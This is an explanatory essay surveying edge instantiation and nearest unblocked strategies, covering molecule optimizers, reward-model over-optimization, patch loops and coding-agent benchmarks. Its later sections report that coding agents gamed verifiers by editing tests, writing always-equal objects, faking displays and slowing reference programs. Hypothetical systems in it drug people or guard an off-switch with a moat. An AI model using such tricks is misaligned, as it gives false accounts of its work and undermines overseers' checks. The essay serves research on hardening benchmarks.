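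Up to the second row, raising U also raises V. A designer who watched only this part would conclude that U was a fine objective. After that, V falls by more and more for each gain in U. Between the last two rows, the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise U by only 1%. If it had stopped at 99% of the maximum, V would have been no lower than at the start.

### When the loss is unlimited

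Under Theorem 1, the omitted attributes end up at their floors, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this may do no harm. Their Theorem 2 gives two conditions for unlimited loss. First, for any level of V, the possible states at or above that level must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep raising or lowering an attribute forever without reaching the cost limit or making V fall below the level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor, and how low depends on the level of V chosen. Maximizing any fixed objective that omits this attribute then eventually takes V below that level.

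A case with two attributes shows why compactness matters. Let V = a + c and U = a, so c is the omitted variable, and start with both attributes at zero. If the cost limit is a + c ≤ 0, each unit of c that the system gives up lets it gain one unit of a. The system therefore drives c to its floor, which is an extreme outcome but does no harm, because V stays at zero however low the floor is.

If the limit is instead e^a + e^c ≤ 2, lowering c frees less and less room for a, which can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The system ends with V at about −9.3 if the floor for c is −10, and at about −99.3 if the floor is −100. In the second case, it gives up 100 units of something people value to gain less than one unit of something else.

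The recommendation example shows only a limited loss, which is probably the more common case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but their model requires the cost to keep falling as an attribute falls. The cost in the example uses squares, so pushing well-being below zero would raise it instead of lowering it. The maximum of U therefore stays at about 14.1 however low the floors are.

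Unlimited loss tends to occur when each additional unit of an attribute benefits people less or requires giving up more. Akin's rule also depends on these diminishing returns. They put the best state for V in the middle, so a system that ends up at an edge loses a lot.

The most doubtful assumption is that everything competes with everything else. It fails for the factory with healthy workers and for many ordinary tasks in which the things people care about have little effect on the score. The assumption becomes more plausible when a system can use more of its surroundings. If it can use nearly all the matter and energy around it, as in the story of the molecular smiles, almost everything people value is made of something it could use.

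### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied a designer who can check the state of the world at regular intervals and change the objective or switch the system off. These checks do not help if the system may behave in the worst possible way. It could destroy a large amount of an attribute the objective omits for a tiny gain in one it includes before the designer can react, so the best guaranteed result comes from switching the system off immediately.

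They therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it gives up no more of an omitted attribute than its gains require. If the designer then names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small increases in U are guaranteed to increase V. Sensitivity is how much V rises for each unit of cost spent on an attribute. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. From the starting state in the table, the designer should name revenue and engagement, let the system run until all four attributes reach 5, and stop.

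This is hard for the designer, who has to know which attributes matter most at each moment, including ones like well-being that they left out because they could not measure them. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the updates, and must not interfere with them. A second remedy is to require the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in U is also a gain in V. Proposals for "low impact" systems have a similar aim. Combining the two remedies reaches the best state for V, but only if the requirements of both are met.

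### Asking for less than the maximum

If the trouble comes from wanting as much as possible, an obvious response is to ask for a fixed amount. Suppose a bakery's system has to produce 200 loaves, and its objective for x loaves is −(x − 200)², which is highest at exactly 200. Its expected score splits into two parts:

E[U] = −Var(x) − (E[x] − 200)²

The second part penalizes an average that misses the target, and any sensible plan can bring it to zero. The first part penalizes variance, the spread of possible results around their average, and a maximizer will try to reduce this too. An ordinary plan that averages 200 loaves with a standard deviation of 5 scores −25. Buying a spare oven might cut the standard deviation to 1, for a score of −1. Buying the flour mill and posting guards along the delivery route might cut it to 0.1, for a score of −0.01. The system takes these extreme measures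 to be more certain of producing an ordinary number of loaves.

The gains shrink quickly, however. The oven adds 24 points, while the mill and guards together add less than 1. A modest penalty for spending money or inconveniencing people would make the system stop at the oven. The argument works against an objective that contains only the target, but it is much weaker against one that also penalizes effort.

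Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about goals that a system either achieves or does not. In the cauldron example, an objective that rises with the amount of water gives 4,000 buckets a higher score than four, so the machine floods the workshop. Scoring a full cauldron 1 and anything less 0 does not remove the problem. Pouring four buckets and shutting down might succeed with probability 99.9%, since a bucket could leak or someone could take water out. The machine can raise the probability to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. This adds only 0.0009 to its expected score, but nothing in the objective counts against it.

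The machine could instead satisfice, which means accepting any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 and not looking for a better one. Yudkowsky objects that flooding the workshop also passes this test. Some other part of the machine may then lead it to choose the flood. For example, the routine that suggests plans might select whichever one takes up the least disk space. The machine might also meet its threshold by building a second machine that is a full maximizer.

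These objections show that satisficing allows an extreme plan, but not that the machine will choose one. Suppose 1,000 plans pass the test and 10 of them flood the workshop. A machine that picks at random among the 1,000 causes a flood 1% of the time, while a maximizer causes one every time if the best-scoring plan is among those 10. The threshold is therefore an improvement unless something in the machine systematically favors extreme plans. Whether anything does depends on the design. Quantilizers are meant to control this by choosing at random from the better part of a set of ordinary options.

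### Uncertainty about the world

The forum post *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's claim on different grounds, arguing that a system will push omitted variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. A real system, however intelligent, would have to account for undiscovered physics, or for rivals who might notice what it was doing. It would therefore hesitate to take irreversible actions and would spend its early efforts on learning. Textbook optimization lets the optimizer try any values in any order, but in reality some choices permanently rule out others.

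A system that maximizes expected score can have reason to hesitate before an irreversible action. Suppose an irreversible plan will score 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, and a safe alternative will score 50. Acting immediately has an expected score of 90. If a day of study lowers the score by 1 point and reveals whether the plan will work, studying first has an expected score of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 94. The system therefore studies first, then carries out the irreversible plan nine times out of ten.

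So the system is cautious, but it protects an omitted variable only to the extent that it might later need that variable to score well on U. Readers of the post raised related objections. Gathering information can itself go to extremes, for instance if the system uses much of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope. Taking control of the planet without killing anyone might also be reversible, so even a cautious system might do it early. The author concedes most of this and suggests that the system might store human DNA as a hedge, in which case eliminating people would not count as irreversible either. The remaining claim is mainly that the extreme outcome would arrive later than Russell's statement suggests.

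### Molecules as large as the rules allow

Programs that design molecules provide the clearest measurements of edge instantiation. One common test objective is based on logP, which measures how much more readily a compound dissolves in oil than in water and affects how a drug moves through the body. Software typically estimates logP by adding a contribution from each atom, so the estimate is nearly linear and every additional oil-loving atom raises the score.

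*Multi-view deep learning based molecule design and structural optimization* (2022) explains that plain logP favors simple hydrocarbons with long chains or large rings. Researchers therefore switched to penalized logP, which subtracts points for large rings and for molecules that are hard to make. The results were still bizarre. The optimizer in *Grammars and reinforcement learning for molecule optimization* (2018) packed in as many aromatic rings as it could, then added many halogen atoms to recover the points it had lost on ease of synthesis. The optimizer in *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* (2020) produced long chains of sulfur, as other methods had before it. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) notes that a very long carbon chain also gets a very high score, and that many models reach such scores without regard to what real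 molecules look like.

The score mostly depends on how large a molecule the search allows. *Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (2024) compares the best scores of earlier programs. Two that limited the molecule's length reached 7.98 and 11.8, while MARS, which had no limit, reached 45.0. JT-VAE also had no limit but reached only 5.30, so the search must still be strong enough to find the extremes that removing the limit allows.

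A measurement from November 2026 shows the tendency directly. Because penalized logP rewards size, Muthyala, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, limited every molecule to 60 atoms, not counting hydrogen. They ran two optimizers, their own and LOL-BO, five times each, with 1,000 molecules evaluated per run. The best molecules averaged 59.8 atoms for their own optimizer and 59.2 for LOL-BO. Among all the molecules evaluated, larger ones tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.63 respectively. LOL-BO scored higher on average, 18.2 compared with 14.8, and its best molecules had long oil-loving chains and, in some runs, unusual clusters of phosphorus.

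These molecules are at an edge in both senses, since they are at or near the size limit and look odd to a chemist. The researchers foresaw the problem with size and set the limit because of it. A budget of 1,000 evaluations was enough to produce the effect, so it does not require anything like a superintelligence.

Another score in the same field, QED, measures how much a molecule resembles a drug. It is highest for properties in the range typical of approved drugs, so it peaks in the middle, like the heating system that aims for 20 °C. Several programs in the 2024 comparison reached a QED of 0.948, including MARS, which scored 45.0 on penalized logP. *Multi-view deep learning based molecule design and structural optimization* reports that its molecules with high QED contained ordinary rings of five or six atoms, while its molecules with high penalized logP were long hydrocarbon chains. The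 shapes of the two objectives explain this difference, as the theorems about corners and middles suggest.

We can't infer from this how often objectives in general have extreme maxima. Penalized logP is famous because it goes wrong, and Muthyala and colleagues kept it out of their main results for that reason. Their most practical experiment is harder to judge. They used their program to redesign iron phthalocyanine, a catalyst that can fail by losing its iron atom. Across 80 designs, the calculated resistance to losing the iron rose from 0.42 to 2.59 electronvolts. The designs' median similarity to the original molecule, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.59 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. The objective does not include catalytic performance, and Muthyala and colleagues draw no conclusion about it. If there is a trade-off between catalytic performance and retaining the iron,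 then performance is an omitted variable of the kind Russell described.

### Learned reward models

Developers of language models often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, and then optimize the language model against its scores. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when this optimization goes too far. They used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized further against a smaller model, the gold score rose at first and then fell, much like V in the recommendation example.

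*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that is small for every option the system could choose from one that is small only for the options someone tested. If the score U and the true value V differ by at most ε for every reachable option, the option with the highest U has a V within 2ε of the best possible. This is because U can overrate the chosen option and underrate the best one by at most ε each. When ε is small, choosing the option with the highest U therefore loses little value, even if that option lies at an extreme.

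Tests on ordinary options do not provide this guarantee. In the recommendation example, a designer could add 14 to U so that it matches V exactly in the starting state. U would then be too high by 4 in the balanced state and by 14 at the maximum, so the error grows as the system moves away from the state the designer checked.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a case in creative writing. Its gold model learned from votes on stories posted to Reddit. Smaller models learned to imitate the gold model's judgments of human-written stories, and then served as judges in training other models to write. One judge, which reasoned in words before giving a verdict, agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of the human-written pairs, up from 60.0% before this training. The writing model trained with that judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to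 501 by step 460. At that point, a writing model whose judge had no such training was rated higher, at 542. On the usual scale for such ratings, a drop from 803 to 501 means that the gold model would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time.

The judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on human-written stories, but produced the writer with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. A judge's accuracy on human-written stories was therefore a poor guide to how reliable it would be under optimization. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the result. The gold model agrees with Reddit's votes only 79% of the time, and no human readers confirmed that the later stories were worse.

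The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall in quality as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. But an imperfect objective does not always produce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of an objective that exceeds V by the same constant everywhere. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the options correctly, so maximizing it does no harm. The paper also cites work on cases where quality rises steadily, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor the options that optimization selects.

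It is less clear that over-optimization is evidence for edge instantiation. Aouad and colleagues explain part of the pattern with a model that has no edges in it. Each possible response has a quality drawn independently from a bell curve, so no response is more extreme than another except in quality. The system learns about quality from M comparisons between pairs of responses, and it may move only a limited distance K from its original behavior. Its average improvement can then be at most

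σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization has nothing more to gain, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify better responses.

Aouad and colleagues increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each reward model made possible. The square root of log M fitted the results very closely, although log M did almost as well. If the improvement were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%.

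Too little information can therefore limit improvement without any tendency toward extremes. Selecting responses that the reward model happens to overrate could also lower quality. This is Goodhart's curse, and it can occur anywhere in the option space. To attribute the fall in quality to edge instantiation, researchers would need to measure the responses themselves, as Muthyala and colleagues did when they counted atoms. The stories in the experiment by Raychev and colleagues had a maximum length, so researchers could start by checking whether the later stories came close to it.

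## Nearest unblocked strategies: a prohibition leads to a similar permitted option

Forbidding a bad option can lead to a similar one that the prohibition only just allows, called a nearest unblocked strategy. Muthyala and colleagues imposed a similar restriction when they limited their molecules to 60 atoms, and the best molecules then averaged more than 59.

### The patch loop

Arbital describes a loop that designers may go through many times. In round i, the system maximizes an objective U_i, and the designers reject the highest-scoring option it can reach, X_i. They add a penalty P_i to exclude X_i, which turns the objective into U_{i+1}. The system's new choice looks acceptable, so they continue developing the system. As it becomes more capable, it can reach more options, and one of these, X_{i+1}, now scores highest. X_{i+1} closely resembles X_i but differs just enough to avoid P_i,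 so the designers need another penalty.

The main illustration is a system whose objective is human happiness, measured by the state of people's brains. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As its options widen, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for giving humans heroin, so the system switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on a prohibited list, and it plans to research a new drug that is not on the list. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so. Further patches lead it to pay humans to administer the drug, and then to advertise heroin so that people will take it voluntarily. After a patch against advertising, the system goes back to helping with the garbage and seems to behave well. Later, once it is too capable for the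 programmers to edit, it finds a way to make people's brains produce their own opiates.

The quiet periods are misleading because each patch worked for the options available at the time. The story also assumes favorable conditions for the programmers, who see each plan before the system carries it out and can change the objective until near the end. Arbital acknowledges that the ending might not be fatal if the system kept checking new kinds of plans with its users and let them correct it.

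### Three preconditions

Arbital predicts the loop only under three conditions. The first is that the system searches in a way that finds substitutes. A planner that chooses actions by their consequences does this, because if heroin produces the desired brain state, a similar chemical probably does too. Other kinds of search can also find substitutes. In Arbital's hypothetical example, a primitive chess program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board because of a flaw in how it picks moves. If the programmer forbids that, the same flaw may send the queen to the left edge.

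The domain must also be rich, meaning that it has too many options near the forbidden one for a designer to describe them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a designer who forbids the center square can check the other eight and confirm that none is as useful. The center is on four of the eight winning lines, each corner is on three, and each remaining square is on two. Drugs are a rich domain, since nobody can check every substance that acts on the brain like heroin.

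Finally, the problem arises only when the designers lack an exact specification of what they want. Chess has too many positions for anyone to list the good moves, but its rules define checkmate exactly. A program that scores points only for winning and still plays badly therefore needs a better search rather than a growing list of forbidden moves.

Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes a patch loop in the history of AI that ended when researchers found a better way to express what they meant. They had been writing logical rules such as "a ringing burglar alarm means a burglar." Earthquakes also set off alarms, so the rules needed exceptions, and the exceptions multiplied. Researchers then replaced the rules with small causal networks in which burglars and earthquakes both make an alarm more likely. If an alarm rings, news of an earthquake therefore makes a burglar less likely. *Patch resistance*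 expresses doubt that human values have such a compact structure. Someone who thinks they do could accept its account of patch loops and still expect the one for human values to end.

### Why the successor lies on the border

Suppose U has a single peak and rises steadily along every straight line toward it, and the system can reach every option on the line between any two reachable options. A patch now forbids an area around the peak.

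From any allowed option that is not on the border of the forbidden area, the system can raise U by moving slightly toward the peak without entering the area. The best allowed option must therefore be on the border. If the patch forbids the border too, there is no best allowed option, and the system gets as close to the border as it can.

For example, let U = 10 − x², which peaks at 10 when x = 0. If the patch forbids every x between −0.5 and 0.5, the best allowed score is 9.75, at x = 0.5 or x = −0.5, only 2.5% below the peak. A smooth peak is nearly flat at the top, so a narrow patch leaves options that score almost as high as the original.

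Even here, the successor need not be the closest allowed option. Suppose instead that U is 10 at the peak and falls by 5 points per unit to the left and 1 point per unit to the right. If the patch extends 1 unit to the left and 3 to the right, the left border scores 5 and the right border scores 7. The system moves 3 units to the right border, although the left border is only 1 unit away.

If the patch is a penalty, making it larger has a limited effect. In the earlier example, where U = 10 − x², suppose a penalty applies to everything within 0.5 of the peak. A penalty of 0.1 doesn't change the system's choice, because the peak still scores 9.9 and the border scores only 9.75. Any penalty above 0.25 moves the system to the border, and a penalty of 100 moves it no further.

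### When the successor is far away

The result changes if U has a second peak, say an option at x = 50 that scores 9. If the patch blocks everything within 0.5 of zero, the best option nearby scores 9.75, so the system stays close. If it blocks everything within 2, the best option nearby scores only 6, so the system jumps to x = 50. The switch happens at a distance of 1, where the two options tie at 9. The system therefore chooses a near neighbor when the patch is narrow, but a wide patch can lead it to a completely different strategy.

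The jump is welcome if x = 50 is what the designer wanted, as when the happiness system goes back to taking out the garbage. But x = 50 might be a bad option that the designer has never considered. In *Patch resistance*, a system that maximizes smiles proposes attaching metal pins to people's lips. When the programmers change its goal to pleasure, it proposes heroin, and after more changes it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world. These are separate extremes, so each is the nearest neighbor of the last only in a loose sense.

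A designer can also force the jump with a series of small patches. Suppose each patch forbids everything within 0.5 of the option the system has just chosen. Three patches, around 0, 0.5 and −0.5, are enough to exclude every nearby option that scores more than 9, because x is a single number.

Suppose each option has d independent features, and U is 10 minus the squared distance from the peak. To exclude everything nearby that scores more than 9, the designer must cover a ball of radius 1 with patches, each a ball of radius 0.5. The large ball has 2^d times the volume of a patch, so this takes at least 2^d patches. With 20 features, that is more than a million. A single patch of radius 1 would also work, but the designer would have to know where the bad region ends, or the system would have to learn it from the smaller patches.

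### Similar means and similar effects

A strategy that replaces a prohibited one can resemble it in its means or in its effects. Injecting people with cocaine resembles injecting them with heroin in both ways. An advertising campaign uses very different means but can leave people just as addicted. Conversely, naloxone has nearly the same molecular structure as the opioid oxymorphone, but it blocks opioids and reverses overdoses.

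A successor is harmful when it has effects similar to those that made the original harmful. Patches often leave these effects in place because they forbid a means while the objective rewards an effect. However, the rewarded effect is not always the harmful one. The route past the school scored well because it was short, and was bad because it endangered children. If the driver bans that road, the next-fastest route will also be short but may endanger nobody. In the happiness example, the programmers object to the same drugged brain state that earns the score, so the harm is much more likely to return.

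The distinction also affects how much the claim predicts. We would already expect a maximizer's next choice to score well. Predicting that it will use similar means is more useful, because the designer then knows where to look, but this prediction can fail, as in the case of the second peak.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, makes a broader claim, which he calls the loophole principle. If a sufficiently intelligent machine stands to gain from some outcome, people will generally be unable to write rules that stop it from bringing about that outcome or "doing something effectively equivalent". The logician Moshe Vardi had suggested giving a robot the goal of fetching coffee without disabling its off-switch. Russell replied that the robot could obey by surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas. Building a moat is very different from disabling a switch but has the same effect,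 so the loophole principle covers distant substitutes for the prohibited action as well as near ones, provided that they do the same harm.

Russell compares such prohibitions to tax law, which people have tried and failed for thousands of years to make free of loopholes. Governments still collect a great deal of tax, so an imperfect prohibition can be worth having. Russell notes that humans leave many loopholes alone because they understand the moral principle behind a law or lack the ingenuity to find a way around it. A machine might not be held back in either way. His principle is hard to test because "sufficiently intelligent" has no stated threshold. If a prohibition works, a defender of the principle can always reply that the machine was not intelligent enough.

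### Eurisko and the wargame

The best-known early case is Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that developed its own rules of thumb. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players build spaceships on a fixed budget and fight with them. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* quotes an account in which the other players laughed at the fleet and then lost to it in every round.

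The fleet consisted mostly of slow, heavily armored ships. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), a draft of proposed rule changes, Housman explained that such "rocks" had won tournaments and that missiles were the best weapon, partly because they weighed nothing and never ran out. Housman proposed limiting ammunition and giving attackers some chance of hitting any ship.

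Eurisko won again in 1982, and the organizers asked Lenat not to take part in 1983. *Hobby Pages* (2025) describes the 1982 fleet as almost the opposite of the first, fast and unarmored, though again with many ships. As a whole, the new fleet looks more like a second peak than a near neighbor of the first. The comparison is rough because the tournament also seems to have allowed more advanced technology each year, and it is unclear which of Housman's proposals it adopted.

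One of Eurisko's tactics had a closer successor. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that a damaged ship at the front could trade places with a fresh one. The organizers then slowed this exchange. By Lenat's account, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed, and one of the new designs was a ship that sank itself when damaged to preserve the fleet's agility. Sinking a damaged ship removes it from the front line, as withdrawing it does, though the two actions are otherwise not much alike.

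Human players also looked for substitutes. The rules limited the number of pilots, and Housman complained that many players tried to get around this by using robots. He proposed making the existing rule against robots more specific.

### Real and simulated laws

Arbital notes that businesses often respond to a new law by doing something that barely complies with it. *Can we rely on law* mentions a military example, Germany's "pocket battleships", which were designed to get around the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty limited Germany's new armored ships to 10,000 tons. The pocket battleships had unusually heavy guns and a declared weight at the limit, but they actually weighed more, so Germany partly worked around the rule and partly broke it.

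In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested the patch loop in an experiment. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with later amendments removed. They then trained a language model to write strategies that did well under the rules, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. A second model simulated the results. When a strategy exploited a loophole, the experiment added a patch against it, and later strategies that violated the patch earned nothing.

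Across the 32 historical systems, the model's strategies matched 61% of the removed amendments. This is weak evidence about patches, because the same model matched 54% when the researchers sampled many strategies from it without patches or further training. The model may also have read about the real loopholes beforehand.

Liu and colleagues' longer runs, which extended the loop from 10 rounds to 100 in five systems, are more relevant. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes. Its later strategies often used the same mechanism as earlier ones while complying with the wording of the patches, as in the systems based on drug patents and credit cards. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that described a visible feature of the exploit and missed its mechanism. But many of these later strategies scored poorly, so the replacement for a forbidden loophole was sometimes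 much less profitable.

They also multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors of up to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many historical loopholes the model eventually found. The single-peak example suggests one reason, which is that the size of a penalty has no effect on a strategy that avoids the penalized outcome.

Under US law, a patent dispute can delay approval of a cheaper generic drug by 30 months. In 2003 Congress limited drug companies to one such delay per generic application. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that another practice, paying a rival to delay its generic, could be challenged under antitrust law. Bills against "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly altered version of a drug, had still not passed in 2026. All three practices hold back cheaper competition by different means.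 But these dates are when the authorities acted, not when the practices began, and companies were already paying rivals before 2003. To show that the 2003 law caused companies to shift to the other practices, researchers would have to count how often each practice was used before and after it.

### Forbidding cheats in words

Paul Christiano commented on Arbital's page that reasonable people would not build a system that maximizes something subject to a list of ad hoc exclusions. Developers of coding agents now build something close to this. A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. A program called a verifier scores its work, usually by running tests. When agents find a way to pass without doing the task, developers forbid that method or change the verifier.

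*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied the effect of instructions. It altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. This is equivalent to removing the honest peak in the two-peak example.

The instructions always told agents not to modify the tests. Some agents complied and found other ways to pass. One wrote an object that evaluated as equal to any text the test compared it with. Others wrote functions that counted the test's calls and changed their output based on the count, or code that recognized the test's exact inputs. On the tasks with contradictory tests from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of these methods and forbidden edits.

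Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder on those tasks. This is disobedience, which the nearest unblocked strategy does not explain. An agent can still take an option that its instructions forbid, and whether it obeys depends on how much weight its training has given to instructions.

Wording made a large difference on shorter programming problems. GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to follow the description and leave the tests alone. The strictest instruction also told them to stop if they found a faulty test, explain the fault, and not tailor their code to pass. Under it, cheating fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. This instruction ruled out the purpose the various cheats shared, so it covered more of them than a ban on editing the tests. But on larger software projects, a similar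 change in wording reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%.

Zhong and colleagues also made the tests read-only, which blocked edits but left the other ways of cheating available. This worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. It would not have helped if Opus 4.1 had found a substitute for every blocked edit, so a model does not automatically switch to a similar cheat when one is blocked.

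Adding an acceptable option brought a bigger improvement. When agents could end an impossible task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the software projects fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. For the OpenAI models, flagging seems to have acted as an attractive alternative to cheating, even though it did not pass the tests.

Clearer wording does not always help. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task about speeding up a training program. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more information about the situation reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. With so few runs, this only hints that an instruction's content matters more than its clarity.

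### Closing the exploits

Developers can also change the environment so that a cheat no longer works. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), several such changes together reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%, while agents still completed about 83% of tasks. The most effective single change, better protection of the evaluation, reduced cheating by 41.5%, which left most of it in place. The agents could succeed honestly, so this result is a better guide to ordinary use than the results from the impossible tasks.

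Other researchers tell a model to look for exploits. Their experiments can show that an unblocked exploit exists, but not how often an agent with ordinary instructions would choose it over honest work.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an exploit for each of ten benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and had a coding agent patch each one. The original exploits then almost completely stopped working. But when the attacker could look for new exploits, only four of the ten patches had reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Retesting only the original exploits would have made nearly every patch look successful.

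Most of the patches that failed were in benchmarks where the agent could interfere with the verifier, for example because both ran in the same process. The agent can then tamper with the verifier in many ways, and a patch against one does little to stop the others. On four benchmarks with better isolation, three rounds of attacks and patches reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to less than 10%, and to zero on two of the four.

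*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names. Others ran a fake display process, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. Each method satisfied the verifier without a working display, and blocking one would have left the other two available.

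Another task rewards fast code. The verifier divides the running time of a reference program by the running time of the agent's program. An agent can cheat by tampering with the clock, but protecting the clock is not enough, because the agent can slow down the reference program instead. One attacking model did this, and the verifier calculated a speedup of 93,862 times.

Zhong and colleagues automated the patch loop with one model that attacked, one that wrote patches, and a check that honest solutions still passed. On KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-processor code, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. KernelBench's tasks share one verifier, so a patch found on one task can protect them all, while Terminal Bench has different tests for each task. That probably explains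 much of the difference. The KernelBench patches also blocked a legitimate way of compiling code. The check missed this because the reference solution did not compile code that way.

Later in the year, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, combined patches with better isolation. They moved the verifier to a separate environment and copied only the agent's output into it. A relatively weak model then ran the patch loop, and stronger models attacked the result. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks:

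| What Claude Opus 5 was doing | Original | After isolation | After patch loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacking with known exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacking with access to the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving tasks honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The prohibitions worked well against known exploits and fairly well against an attacker that had to guess how the verifier worked. An attacker that could read the code still succeeded in most attempts. Isolation alone barely affected this attacker, because it could still look for flaws in how the verifier checked the output.

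Zeng and colleagues also tested whether it helps to search again after each patch. For comparison, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated task and then repaired its verifier once. With checks to protect honest solutions, the attacker that could read the code succeeded 83.3% of the time after this single repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Without those checks, the single repair lowered the attacker's success rate to 72.5%, but honest solving fell to 83.0%.

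## Cases that separate the three claims

An attack that gets past a repaired verifier may surprise the developers and also closely resemble the attack they just blocked. Many real cases fit two or three of the claims, which may be why people disagree about how the claims are related.

### Competing rankings

On Arbital's page about edge instantiation, Yudkowsky calls it a special case of the unforeseen maximum, which he calls a special case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation. Another Arbital page describes edge instantiation as a special case of Goodhart's curse instead. A commenter on Arbital's page about unforeseen maximums asked whether they differ from edge instantiation at all, and suggested that they are a special case of it, in which an edge case scores much higher than anything the programmers had in mind. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a forum post, lists edge instantiation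 among several ideas related to the curse without ranking them.

One of Yudkowsky's examples also combines a nearest unblocked strategy with edge instantiation. The owner of the cauldron tries to prevent a flood by forbidding the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The machine stays within the limit by building helpers, which build more helpers, and together they flood the workshop. Yudkowsky calls this a case of the nearest unblocked neighbor and then describes the new plan as lying on a new extreme edge. Both descriptions fit, so the example cannot show how the two ideas differ.

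A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that one idea is a special case of another. An extreme option that the designer listed and expected refutes Yudkowsky's claim that edge instantiation is a special case of unforeseen maximums. A surprising option in the middle of the range refutes the reader's claim that unforeseen maximums are a special case of edge instantiation.

Unforeseen maximums can be classed as a kind of perverse instantiation if we count only the harmful ones, but not if we include harmless ones. For example, the polynomial method for multiplying matrices was missing from the specialists' list, yet it was what they wanted.

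Classing edge instantiation under Goodhart's curse fails when the objective is exactly right. If the owner of the workshop described earlier wants only money, spending all 10 hours on the more profitable product is a corner solution, but it is also the best option by V, and the objective doesn't overstate anything. Goodhart's curse can also occur without an edge. Arbital's page *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, estimated with a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, estimated with a standard deviation of $100. If the errors follow bell curves, a system that picks the highest estimate will choose one of the bad actions about 90% of the time. The ten actions are unrelated, and none is at an extreme of anything.

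Cases are hard to place firmly under Goodhart's curse because *Goodhart's Curse* concedes that nobody has convincingly written out its exact conditions. In one of its examples, a measured quantity and a hidden one are positively correlated and follow bell curves. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8, an option that measures 3 standard deviations above average is expected to be 2.4 above average in the hidden quantity. The measurement overstates the hidden quantity, but picking the highest measurement is still the best policy.

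The closest relative of edge instantiation is probably extremal Goodhart, from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks a goal under ordinary conditions but may stop doing so when the measure takes an extreme value. Edge instantiation is about extreme options rather than extreme scores. A maximizer always reaches the highest score it can, but the option that achieves it may be an ordinary one, such as setting the heating to 20 °C.

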